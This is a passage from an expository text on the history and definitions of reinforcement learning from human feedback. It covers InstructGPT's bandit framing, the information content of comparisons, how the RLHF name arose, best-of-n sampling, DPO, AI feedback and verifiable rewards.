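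Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's training setting a "bandit environment". The term comes from slot machines, which people used to call one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them pulls one arm, receives a payout and chooses again, and the pull doesn't affect what the machines do next. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also receives some information before each choice. For InstructGPT, that information is a customer's prompt, each arm is a complete answer, and the payout is the reward model's score. The episode then ends, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last.

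Hopper trained in a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action affects the situation the policy faces next. If the robot pushes off too weakly, it will be too low a moment later to complete the turn, whatever it does with its joints. The policy has to learn these consequences by trying actions in the simulator. A text policy has no such consequences to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the bandit view leaves out situations and transitions and keeps only the choice among responses.

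There are far too many possible responses to try each one. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10²²⁵ sequences of 48 tokens, the maximum length of a summary in 2020. The model therefore has to build its reply token by token, and in this sense single tokens are still steps. *From r to Q* (2024) defines this process formally. Each new state is the old text with one token added, so the old text and the chosen token fully determine it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers this way, treating each token as a time step, but the reward model gave a score only at the end.

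The two descriptions agree on the quantity that training tries to increase. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

log π(reply) = Σ log π(token, given the text before it)

A KL penalty on the whole reply equals the sum of the penalties on its tokens, and the reward model's score is the same either way.

In practice, the difference is how training divides the credit for that score. PPO's value function gives each token its own advantage. Lambert contrasts this with the bandit-style approach, common with the newer algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which gives every token in a reply the same advantage. If a reply scores above average, training then encourages a token that introduces a factual error as much as the rest.

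In the robot project, the reward model gave every time step its own reward. The project also discounted later rewards by 0.5% per step, so a reward 200 steps away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The summarisation projects used no discount.

Researchers disagree about how much the token-level description adds. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that producing tokens is only a way of constructing the bandit's arm, meaning the whole answer, and that under the usual assumptions GRPO is equivalent to a form of SFT on the model's own filtered answers. Its analysis concerns rewards from an automatic checker, so it does not directly apply to human preferences. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the bandit view ignores how language models write, and proposes rewards for individual tokens. But in all the projects described here people judged whole texts, so any reward for a single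 token has to be inferred from those judgements.

Neither description includes the user's next message. InstructGPT's episodes ended with the reply, so training reflected the reply's later effects only as far as the labellers had anticipated them.

### From a backflip to a stranger's request

The researchers who wanted a backflip also judged the clips, so nobody had to guess what anyone else had in mind.

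For summaries, the researchers had to explain their standard to other people. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests they shared a standard and much of their disagreement came from details one person had missed, though people may also give way in a discussion without being convinced.

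InstructGPT's labellers had to work out what an unknown customer wanted. Their instructions were to favour answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and to remember that "football" does not always mean the American game. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. For a time they also recorded whether an output was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

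Discussion helps less with instruction-following, because the customer who knows what the prompt meant isn't taking part. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about as often as the summary labellers did, but they could agree on a wrong guess about what the customer wanted.

### From continuous questions to batches

In 2017, the robot practised while people compared clips of its latest attempts. For the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 comparisons, so that new comparisons had enough influence.

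The 2019 project kept this arrangement for summaries. The program paused RL whenever the labellers fell behind schedule, and tried to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting for them. Ziegler and colleagues found that a bug in any part of the system broke the whole run, and that they could hardly improve one part without switching the others off. These problems, and the difficulty of checking labels quickly enough, led them to recommend collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while a policy trains against it.

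In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, but had no fixed plan for which models' summaries to include. The collection took many months, and labellers may gradually change their standards over that time. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between the SFT model's summaries and the Reddit users' summaries in most batches. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

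InstructGPT followed the same pattern, and most of its comparisons involved answers from SFT models. This was feasible partly because the first answers from a fine-tuned GPT-3 already include good and bad responses to most kinds of request. The first clips from an untrained Hopper, by contrast, contain no backflips, so they can teach a reward model very little about good ones. The KL penalty then keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the labellers have judged, which reduces the need to keep collecting new comparisons.

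Judging text is also slow. People spent thousands of hours on the 2020 comparisons, which is at least about two minutes per comparison, while comparing two clips took a few seconds. Expensive computers would therefore have sat idle if training had waited for people's judgments.

### How much information the judgements contain

OpenAI said in 2017 that the backflip needed "900 bits of feedback". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a pair and 2 for the best of four. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders and nine in 362,880, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine.

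| Project | Judgements | Most bits per judgement | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Summaries, 2019 (each model) | 60,000 | 2 | 120,000 |
| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 1 | 65,000 |
| InstructGPT | 33,207 | 4.6 to 18.5 | 150,000 to 610,000 |

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, not 36, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C.

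Noise brings the real amounts well below these limits. In the 2020 data, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person finds it independently with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which comes to 72% when q is about 0.83. The information in one such answer is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

or about a third of a bit, which reduces the 65,000 bits to roughly 22,000. The assumptions are crude, since some pairs are much harder than others and some have no right answer. Still, they predict that the majority vote of three labellers should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%.

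An answer also adds little if the reward model could already predict it. When the model correctly gives one option a 90% chance of being preferred, the answer provides only about 0.47 bits of information on average. The robot project tried to avoid such questions by showing people the pairs on which its reward models disagreed.

Ties can raise or lower the count. The robot's judges could answer "tie", and a choice among three answers can carry up to 1.6 bits, so 900 is not strictly the maximum. The formula used to train InstructGPT's reward model has no term for ties, so the model has fewer pairs to learn from when a labeller ranks answers equally.

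Even the largest total, 610,000 bits, would take up only 76 kilobytes. The 900 bits for the backflip would fit into 113 bytes, about a line or two of plain text. Hopper learned mostly from about 70 hours of simulated practice, and the language models learned mostly from pretraining. The reward models for text benefited from pretraining too. In the 2020 project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

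InstructGPT's example answers could hold far more information than its rankings. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, and answers to the labellers' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, so each could carry nearly 600 bits. But much of that information is about which of several equally good words the labeller chose, while all the information in a ranking is about which answers are better.

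The totals also don't measure how hard a task is. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons, a third of the number used for single backflips in 2017. The 2023 reward model took earlier movements into account, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has rotated. The robot failed to learn the double backflip with a reward model that scored each moment separately.

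### What all three have in common

All three projects collected people's comparisons of outputs, fitted a reward model to them with some form of the Bradley–Terry formula, and used RL to train a policy on the reward model's scores. In all three, most of the compared outputs came from the policy or earlier versions of it.

All three projects used policy gradient methods for RL, but only the language projects used PPO. In each project, the judges saw some outputs from policies already trained with RL, although these were a minority for InstructGPT.

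## How one name came to cover all three

None of the four main papers on these projects has "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in its title. The 2017 and 2019 titles end in "human preferences", and those from 2020 and 2022 end in "human feedback". The name and its acronym became common towards the end of this period, and researchers then applied them to the earlier work.

### What the researchers called their work

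Christiano and colleagues never use the acronym in the 2017 paper or its appendices. They describe their approach as learning "a reward function from human feedback" and then optimising it. They come closest to the modern name when they say that other people's experiments involved "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback". They probably wrote "actual" because they had just discussed a project in which a statistical model supplied the answers.

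The experiments they had in mind included TAMER, COACH and a prosthetic arm controller that learned from its trainer's responses. James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced the COACH algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). A person watches the system and responds with praise or criticism, and each response directly makes the system's recent actions more or less likely, without a reward model. MacGlashan's team had noticed that people praise a behaviour less once the system has mastered it, whereas a reward function would keep rewarding it. COACH therefore treats a response as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the system's current behaviour.

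In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues adapted COACH to deep neural networks and taught an agent simple Minecraft tasks in 10 to 15 minutes. They use the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for TAMER. They also contrast their "direct human feedback" with the 2017 project, which they describe as an attempt to learn human preferences. So in early 2019, a specialist could use "human feedback" to distinguish their work from the project that people now cite as the origin of RLHF.

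The two companies behind that project had not settled on a word either. OpenAI announced it as "Learning from human preferences" and DeepMind as "Learning through human feedback".

Ziegler and colleagues open their 2019 abstract with "Reward learning", meaning "building a model of reward by asking humans questions". Stiennon and colleagues also write of "reward learning" in 2020, but they call their trained summarisers "human feedback models". They describe earlier work on summaries as the most closely related to theirs, and place work on training agents in simulated environments in "a related line of research", although Christiano led their team.

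### The acronym

The acronym was in print by December 2021, and earlier uses may well exist. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied simple ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested reward models, which they call preference models, and mention "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" as one use for them, citing the 2017 robot paper.

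Ouyang and colleagues followed in March 2022 with the InstructGPT paper, which cites both the 2017 and the 2020 papers for RLHF. They present the robot work, which had been treated in 2020 as a related line of research, as the start of RLHF. They write that researchers first developed the technique for "simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games" and later applied it to summaries. They call InstructGPT "a direct application of RLHF" to a wider range of language tasks.

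Four of the six people who wrote the 2017 robot paper took part in this renaming. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown also co-wrote the paper by Askell and colleagues, and Christiano and Leike also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Christiano has since extended the name to even earlier work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he describes his own part in "RLHF work" and dates his first post on the topic to 2015.

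It is reasonable to apply the name to the earlier work, since the projects share a procedure. But this can mislead people searching the literature, because "RLHF" doesn't appear in the 2017 paper's own text. It can also make the history look more planned than it was. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a comment written soon after InstructGPT's release, describes the model as the culmination of a series of papers that began in 2017, which puts the "arrival" of RLHF about five years after the first paper.

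The abbreviation took time to settle. In online discussions of AI safety, some people wrote RLFHF, with an F for "from". *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) uses "Reinforcement from Human Feedback", or RFHF, and presents it as the usual name for the last part of InstructGPT's training.

There was also some doubt about whether the R stood for "reinforcement" or "reward". One participant in an online discussion searched Google for the acronym together with each full name and found 564 results for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and none for "reward learning from human feedback". That settled which name people used, but the argument for "reward" was that the hard part is turning people's judgements into an objective, which something other than RL could then optimise. Ziegler and colleagues' wording in 2019 fits this view better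 than the name that became standard.

### One stage or the whole procedure

Even the InstructGPT paper uses the acronym in two ways. Ouyang and colleagues introduce RLHF as the technique that turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. But when they report that test scores fell "during RLHF fine-tuning", they mean only the last stage, training with PPO. They also describe the prompts for that stage as inputs for RLHF.

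Lambert also uses the term both ways. His three steps of RLHF begin with SFT, but in his summary of the InstructGPT recipe, RLHF is the third step. In *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, an explainer on IBM's website, Bergmann counts four phases by including pretraining.

The difference matters when people compare methods. Lambert recalls that in 2023 many people said "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", meaning that developers could skip RLHF. Instruction tuning is SFT on examples of requests and good responses. The claim makes sense only if RLHF means the stages after SFT, because under the three-step definition instruction tuning is the first step of RLHF.

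### The older name: preference-based RL

Researchers already had a name for learning from comparisons, preference-based RL. Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. One was the French group, and Christiano and colleagues built on its later work on ranking robot behaviour. The idea was to infer the objective from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours or actions is better, instead of from numerical rewards.

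Researchers disagree about how much this older name covers. Some restrict it to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, which would exclude all three projects because they fit a reward model first. Others also include methods that fit a reward model, so all three qualify.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that the 2017 paper uses the term, but "preference-based" appears there only in the titles of works in its reference list. The nearest phrase in its main text, "reinforcement learning from preferences rather than absolute reward values", also describes other people's research.

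The survey also dates the coining of "RLHF" to the papers of 2021 and 2022 and the ChatGPT announcement. That may be right for the acronym, but the full phrase was already in use for TAMER in 2019.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose to treat RLHF as the broad category. In their definition, it includes any approach in which human feedback sets the objective of an RL system. Preference-based RL is then one part of it. Another part is semi-supervised RL, a name that Christiano proposed in 2016 for training in which the system receives feedback on only some of its experience. They list ten kinds of feedback, all of which count as RLHF:

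| Kind of feedback | Narrower name that also covers it |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of two behaviours | Preference-based RL |
| Rankings of several behaviours | Preference-based RL |
| Preferences between situations | Preference-based RL |
| Preferences between single actions | Preference-based RL |
| Marking a behaviour as good or bad | Semi-supervised RL |
| Numerical scores | Semi-supervised RL |
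| Corrections | None |
| Advice about which action to take | None |
| Implicit feedback | None |
| Comments in ordinary language | None |

People in all three projects compared or ranked outputs, so by this list all three did preference-based RL. The broader name adds nothing to that description, but it is useful for methods such as TAMER, where people give scores, or for systems that learn from a spoken correction.

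Kaufmann and colleagues present this definition as their own interpretation of how most researchers now use the terms, and acknowledge that there is no general agreement. Their survey covers less than the definition allows, concentrating on methods that learn a reward model from people interactively, without making the system wait for each answer. But the definition has support from within the older field, since one of the survey's authors, Eyke Hüllermeier, had co-written a 2012 paper with "preference-based reinforcement learning" in its title.

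### How ChatGPT narrowed the term

Ordinary use of the term narrowed even as specialists widened its definition. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it named RLHF as the training method and referred readers to InstructGPT. Most people first encountered the term this way, as an explanation of why a chatbot answered questions so well, and had no reason to associate it with robots.

Lambert writes that RLHF became best known through ChatGPT and that in early 2023 it accounted for much of the interest in post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining. Companies and academic groups trying to build similar chatbots needed a training method to follow, and the one OpenAI had published was InstructGPT's.

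*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) still defines RLHF broadly, as a set of techniques for using human feedback to avoid designing a complex reward function. But it describes training agents on control problems as "early work in RLHF" and says recent developments centre on language models.

Other definitions exclude the early work. According to *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), RLHF learns a reward model from "human feedback on completions generated by a language model", typically after supervised fine-tuning. Hopper's backflip would not count under this definition, because its clips did not come from a language model.

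Lambert's textbook calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference" for early work, and it also compares standard RL with RLHF for language models in a table covering six differences. The robot project matches standard RL on five of them, including the starting policy and how often the reward arrives. It matches RLHF only in the source of its reward, a model trained on human preferences. Someone who learned the term from chatbots would probably not recognise the robot project as RLHF from a technical description, unless they regarded the learned reward as the defining feature.

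Lambert says that in everyday use RLHF is now "synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches", some of which involve no RL. He prefers "preference fine-tuning" for the wider group of methods that train language models on preferences, including RLHF. That name reuses "preference" from the 2017 paper's title, but "fine-tuning" limits it to models that have already had some training.

### A mistake that the shared name encourages

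Bergmann defines RLHF broadly and mentions that people also call it "reinforcement learning from human preferences". But Bergmann then mixes up the projects when recounting the history, crediting the 2017 paper with introducing PPO and saying that this greatly reduced the cost of gathering human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for the robots and A2C for the Atari games. John Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in a separate 2017 paper, which Ziegler and colleagues cite when they use PPO for text. Christiano and colleagues credit their separate reward model with cutting the human interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or about a thousandfold.

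InstructGPT and the summarisation projects all used PPO, so readers who think of RLHF as one method introduced by the 2017 paper can easily assume that the paper also introduced PPO. Torne and colleagues made a similar mistake in their robotics paper, so it is not confined to popular explainers. PPO and TRPO also have the same lead author and a similar purpose, which probably adds to the confusion.

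Bergmann also lists two game-playing systems as "RLHF-trained": OpenAI Five, which beat professional players at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat professionals at StarCraft II. Neither learned its objective from people's judgements of its play. OpenAI Five played against itself and received a reward that its developers had written, based on winning and on events during the game. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games, which gave it examples to copy rather than feedback on its own behaviour, and then trained by RL, mainly on whether it won.

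Dota 2 and StarCraft II have a winner, so the two companies that built systems to play them did not need people to say which play was better. People can easily assume these systems were trained with RLHF, because the same companies had published the 2017 paper, which included video games. That mistake greatly exaggerates what human feedback had achieved by 2019. In the 2017 experiments, the system trained on human comparisons could not get past the first level of Qbert, a far simpler game.

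Another slip, this one about language models, is Bergmann's explanation that PPO's clipping range limits how far the policy can move from a frozen copy of the initial model. The KL penalty does that, while clipping limits only the change in each update.

### Other ways to divide the history

Dividing this history into three meanings is convenient but not official. The InstructGPT paper suggests two parts, with robots and games first and language afterwards, and Lambert and colleagues draw a similar line. On technical grounds, a single division probably fits best there, because the 2020 summarisers and InstructGPT share most of their method.

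Lambert's textbook also uses three periods, but divides them differently. The first runs to 2018, the second covers language models from 2019 to 2022, and the third begins with ChatGPT. This groups InstructGPT with the summarisers and separates it from ChatGPT, which was trained in nearly the same way. Lambert's periods are based on the growth of public and commercial interest, while the division into robots, summaries and instructions is based on what people had to judge.

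Any of these divisions leaves out related work. In 2019, the same year as OpenAI's first summarisation paper, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summariser with RL. Stiennon and colleagues report that people preferred its summaries to those of a system trained to maximise ROUGE. Other researchers had already used human feedback as a reward for translation and dialogue systems. These projects are part of the same history, but people rarely think of them when they hear "RLHF", partly because the papers that popularised the name came from OpenAI and Anthropic and mainly followed the work that led to their own models.

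## Which training methods count as RLHF

Every definition of RLHF covers InstructGPT. The definitions disagree about methods that keep part of its procedure and replace the rest, and four questions are enough to tell those methods apart:

1. Did people judge the outputs?
2. Did the developers fit a reward model to the judgements?
3. Did they use RL?
4. Is the system a language model?

Casper and colleagues' definition requires human feedback, a reward model and some way of optimising the policy, normally RL. Kaufmann and colleagues require human feedback and RL, but not a reward model. The definition in *Would I Lie To You?* also requires a language model. Lambert's term "preference fine-tuning" requires a language model too, but not RL.

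### A program in place of the judge

Many of the 2017 results came from synthetic comparisons, in which a program picked the clip with the higher true reward. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often scored zero, and the program recorded a tie.

The program saved a lot of time. When Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method on Atari games, they ran each version three times, and the program gave 5,500 answers in each run. People would have needed 14 to 23 hours to answer for one version of one game, at three to five seconds per answer.

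These runs fitted a reward model and used RL, but no person judged the clips, so they don't count as RLHF under any definition that requires human feedback. They are still good evidence about the rest of the method, because training uses an answer the same way whether a person or a program gave it. They can't show whether people can give the answers. In Qbert, the system trained on the program's answers eventually came close to ordinary RL on the true score, while the one trained on people's answers never got past the first level.

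Robotics researchers still work this way. Two of the methods that *SP3O* (2026) tests on simulated bodies make ten attempts before each update and learn from all 45 possible pairs. A program supplies the preferences by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the total rewards, and there is no reward model. The subtitle, "Reinforcement Learning from Segment Preferences without Reward Modeling", accurately leaves out the word "human".

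### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers. It can improve a language model's output without further training. Stiennon and colleagues used it with summaries.

OpenAI's WebGPT is the best-known early example. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, in which the model could search, follow links and save quotations to support its answer. The model first imitated about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The researchers then fitted reward models to about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and tried two ways of using them:

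| Method, with the 175-billion-parameter model | How often people preferred it to the imitation model |
|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 58% |
| Best of 64, no RL | 68% |

Applying best-of-n to the RL model brought no significant further benefit, so the researchers left RL out of their main models. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n did better partly because the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites before the reward model scores what it found. The disadvantage is that the model has to generate 64 answers to every question, and the researchers found RL more useful when less computation was available for answering.

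The 2020 summarisation project had also compared best-of-n and PPO. Stiennon and colleagues report in an appendix that when the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the SFT model.

There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let u(y) be the share of the original model's texts that score lower than text y. For y to be chosen, it has to beat n − 1 other samples, which happens with probability u(y) raised to the power n − 1, and y could be any of the n samples. If ties are negligible and every single text is rare, the chance of ending up with y is therefore very nearly

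ρ(y) × n × u(y)ⁿ⁻¹

where ρ is the original model's probability, as before. The best policy under a KL penalty has the form ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The two expressions match if the reward is log u(y) and β is 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore gives the same result as perfect RL with a KL penalty, for a reward that depends only on how a text ranks. With n = 64, a text at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times as likely as before, and no text can become more than 64 times as likely.

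When the reward model's own scores are used instead of ranks, best-of-n only approximately matches the KL-constrained optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that it comes close for long texts if n grows exponentially with their length. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), a fixed n doesn't guarantee this in general. In one of the paper's examples, best-of-n stays clearly short of the optimum until n is about 50. The paper's alternative picks one of the n samples at random, favouring high scores, and its distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

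Best-of-n can also over-optimise. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, with a well-chosen n and a reasonably accurate reward model, best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate for a method of this kind. But if n is too large, it begins to select answers that score well only under the reward model.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model trained on human judgements to select among a model's outputs. It involves no RL and leaves the policy unchanged, so Kaufmann and colleagues' definition excludes it. Casper and colleagues' definition includes it only if selecting outputs counts as optimising the policy. In practice, people don't apply these definitions strictly. Lambert, for example, lists WebGPT among the early successes of RLHF, although the best version of WebGPT used no RL.

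Developers can also train the model to imitate the selected answers and then repeat the process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls best-of-n a legitimate "RL" method, with RL in quotation marks, partly because of this use. The policy does change in this version, and it learns from its own scored samples, as in RL. But it learns only from the selected answers, whereas PPO also makes low-scoring answers less likely.

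### text-davinci-002

In 2022, many people who wanted to study an RLHF model used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered to customers as an InstructGPT model, but OpenAI had not trained that model with the RLHF method described in the InstructGPT paper.

The mistake became widely known through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture that was first published as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". "Mode collapse" here means that a model repeatedly gives nearly the same output when many would be reasonable. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always answered that there is no one answer to this question. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, it gave 97 far more often than other numbers, while the original GPT-3's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more common.

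The post also describes changing words in the middle of an answer and letting the model continue. The model often adjusted to the change and then returned to its original ending, sometimes word for word.

RL looked like a natural explanation because it rewards only high-scoring answers and can make a model concentrate on a few of them. Pretraining, by contrast, penalises a model for being more confident than the text justifies, so the model should learn to spread its probability over all plausible continuations.

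The author later heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* now has a shorter title and opens with a correction, in which the author asks readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text gives RLHF as the way this model was trained. The rest of the text is unchanged. A separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, repeats the correction for people who had read the original. Before then, the author had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

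In a side note to its InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI said that the models available to customers were trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". In a later index of its models, OpenAI called this method FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The index listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME, and text-davinci-003 under PPO with a reward model.

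For text-davinci-002, people judged the outputs, but the index mentions neither a reward model nor RL, so its training doesn't count as RLHF under any definition that requires RL. RL may still have influenced the model indirectly. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those had been trained with RL, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate their behavior.

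Selecting samples can also narrow a model's output without any RL. If labellers give one kind of answer the top rating 60% of the time and another kind 6% of the time, keeping only the top-rated answers makes the ratio of the first kind to the second ten times as high in the training data.

The observations still stood after the correction, but the evidence for their explanation was gone. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then compared several models and found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF models. Some RLHF models even gave more varied output than the models they started from. These were early experiments, and RL can cause mode collapse if it goes on too long, as the 2020 summaries about stubborn landlords show.

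People still disagree about how much OpenAI was to blame. *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, a forum thread from early 2025, accuses the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. One commenter disputes that OpenAI explicitly lied, but agrees that the documentation was easy to misread and that the company did little to clear up the confusion. The mistake was likely because "InstructGPT" meant the models trained with PPO in the paper, while on OpenAI's website it also included models trained without PPO.

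### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without RL or a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective that the summarisation projects and InstructGPT used.

The derivation takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

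r(y) = β log( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for any two answers to the same prompt. It therefore cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β log( π*(A) / ρ(A) ) − β log( π*(B) / ρ(B) )

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can calculate. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training, π, in place of π*. If people preferred A, the loss is

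loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) ], where d = β log( π(A) / ρ(A) ) − β log( π(B) / ρ(B) )

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that a text's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's current probability of writing it and its original probability. Fitting the scores to the comparisons therefore changes the policy directly.

DPO leads to the same result in the earlier example with two summaries. The original model wrote A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the rewards were 0 and 1, and with β = 0.5 the best policy gave A about 0.55 and B about 0.45. DPO uses only people's preferences, not those rewards. People prefer B about 73% of the time, which is what a reward difference of 1 predicts. For a policy with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the score of B is 0.5 × log(0.45/0.1), or about 0.75, and the score of A is 0.5 × log(0.55/0.9), or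 about −0.25. The difference is 1, so this policy predicts the 73% correctly and further DPO training would not change it.

Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. The step is larger when the current scores rank the other answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue.

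DPO's match with RLHF depends on the assumption that the policy can give any probability to any text. Real networks don't meet this assumption, because their parameters link the probabilities of different texts. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use a very small example to show what can go wrong.

Suppose a model can give three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Its one adjustable number, θ, sets their probabilities in the proportions exp(θ) : exp(−θ) : 1. θ starts at 0, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People tend to prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which also makes the second answer less likely, even though it is the best. With β = 2, θ ends up at about 0.5, the second answer's probability falls from 33%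 to 19%, and the average reward drops to about 1.88. RL with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ instead.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables that correct for this, and report that it agrees better with human preferences than ordinary DPO. They also mention an earlier finding that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers relative to each other, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The probability they lose goes to other texts that nobody compared.

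Writers disagree about what to call DPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as "RL-free", and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts it with "classical RLHF". But *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), which is about generating text such as Amazon reviews in a particular user's style, adopts DPO as "the reinforcement learning algorithm". Some of the paper's training pairs use other customers' reviews or machine-written ones as the rejected text, so those pairs don't require human comparisons.

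In its original form, DPO uses human judgements but no RL, and its reward model is only implicit in the policy's probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues' definition excludes it, and Casper and colleagues' definition also excludes it if the reward model has to be a separate step. Lambert's term "preference fine-tuning" includes it. DPO also comes close to preference-based RL in the narrow sense, where a policy trains directly on preferences.

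### AI feedback

Training with AI feedback still uses a reward model and RL, but a language model replaces some or all of the human judges. The standard example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a given principle. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, and then use it to train the assistant with RL.

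In methods that use a model as the judge, people supply only the judge's written instructions, so Rafailov and colleagues call the human part "weak supervision". People also influence the result indirectly, because the judge was itself trained on human feedback.

Many researchers call training on AI judgments RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Whether it is also RLHF depends on whether the written principles that guide the AI judge count as human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues' list of feedback types includes comments in ordinary language, but those comments are about the system's behaviour, whereas people write principles before they see any output. Constitutional AI as a whole still meets their definition because people judged helpfulness, but a system with only AI judges would not.

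The difference matters most for errors, because an AI judge can check far more answers than human labellers can but repeats its mistakes across all of them. The people who wrote the principles may never see the cases where it misinterpreted them.

By 2026, AI judges were an established part of training. Lambert devotes a chapter to synthetic data, with sections on Constitutional AI, models built for judging, and rubrics, the written criteria an AI judge uses to mark an answer. DPO can use AI judgements too, so a DPO stage in a training recipe doesn't show that people compared the answers. But Lambert also writes that preference data is such a rich source that this style of training is difficult to replace.

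### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program may compare the final number in a maths solution with the known result, or run code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The name comes from the work on Tülu 3, an openly documented language model that Lambert and others released in November 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous two months later with its reasoning model R1.

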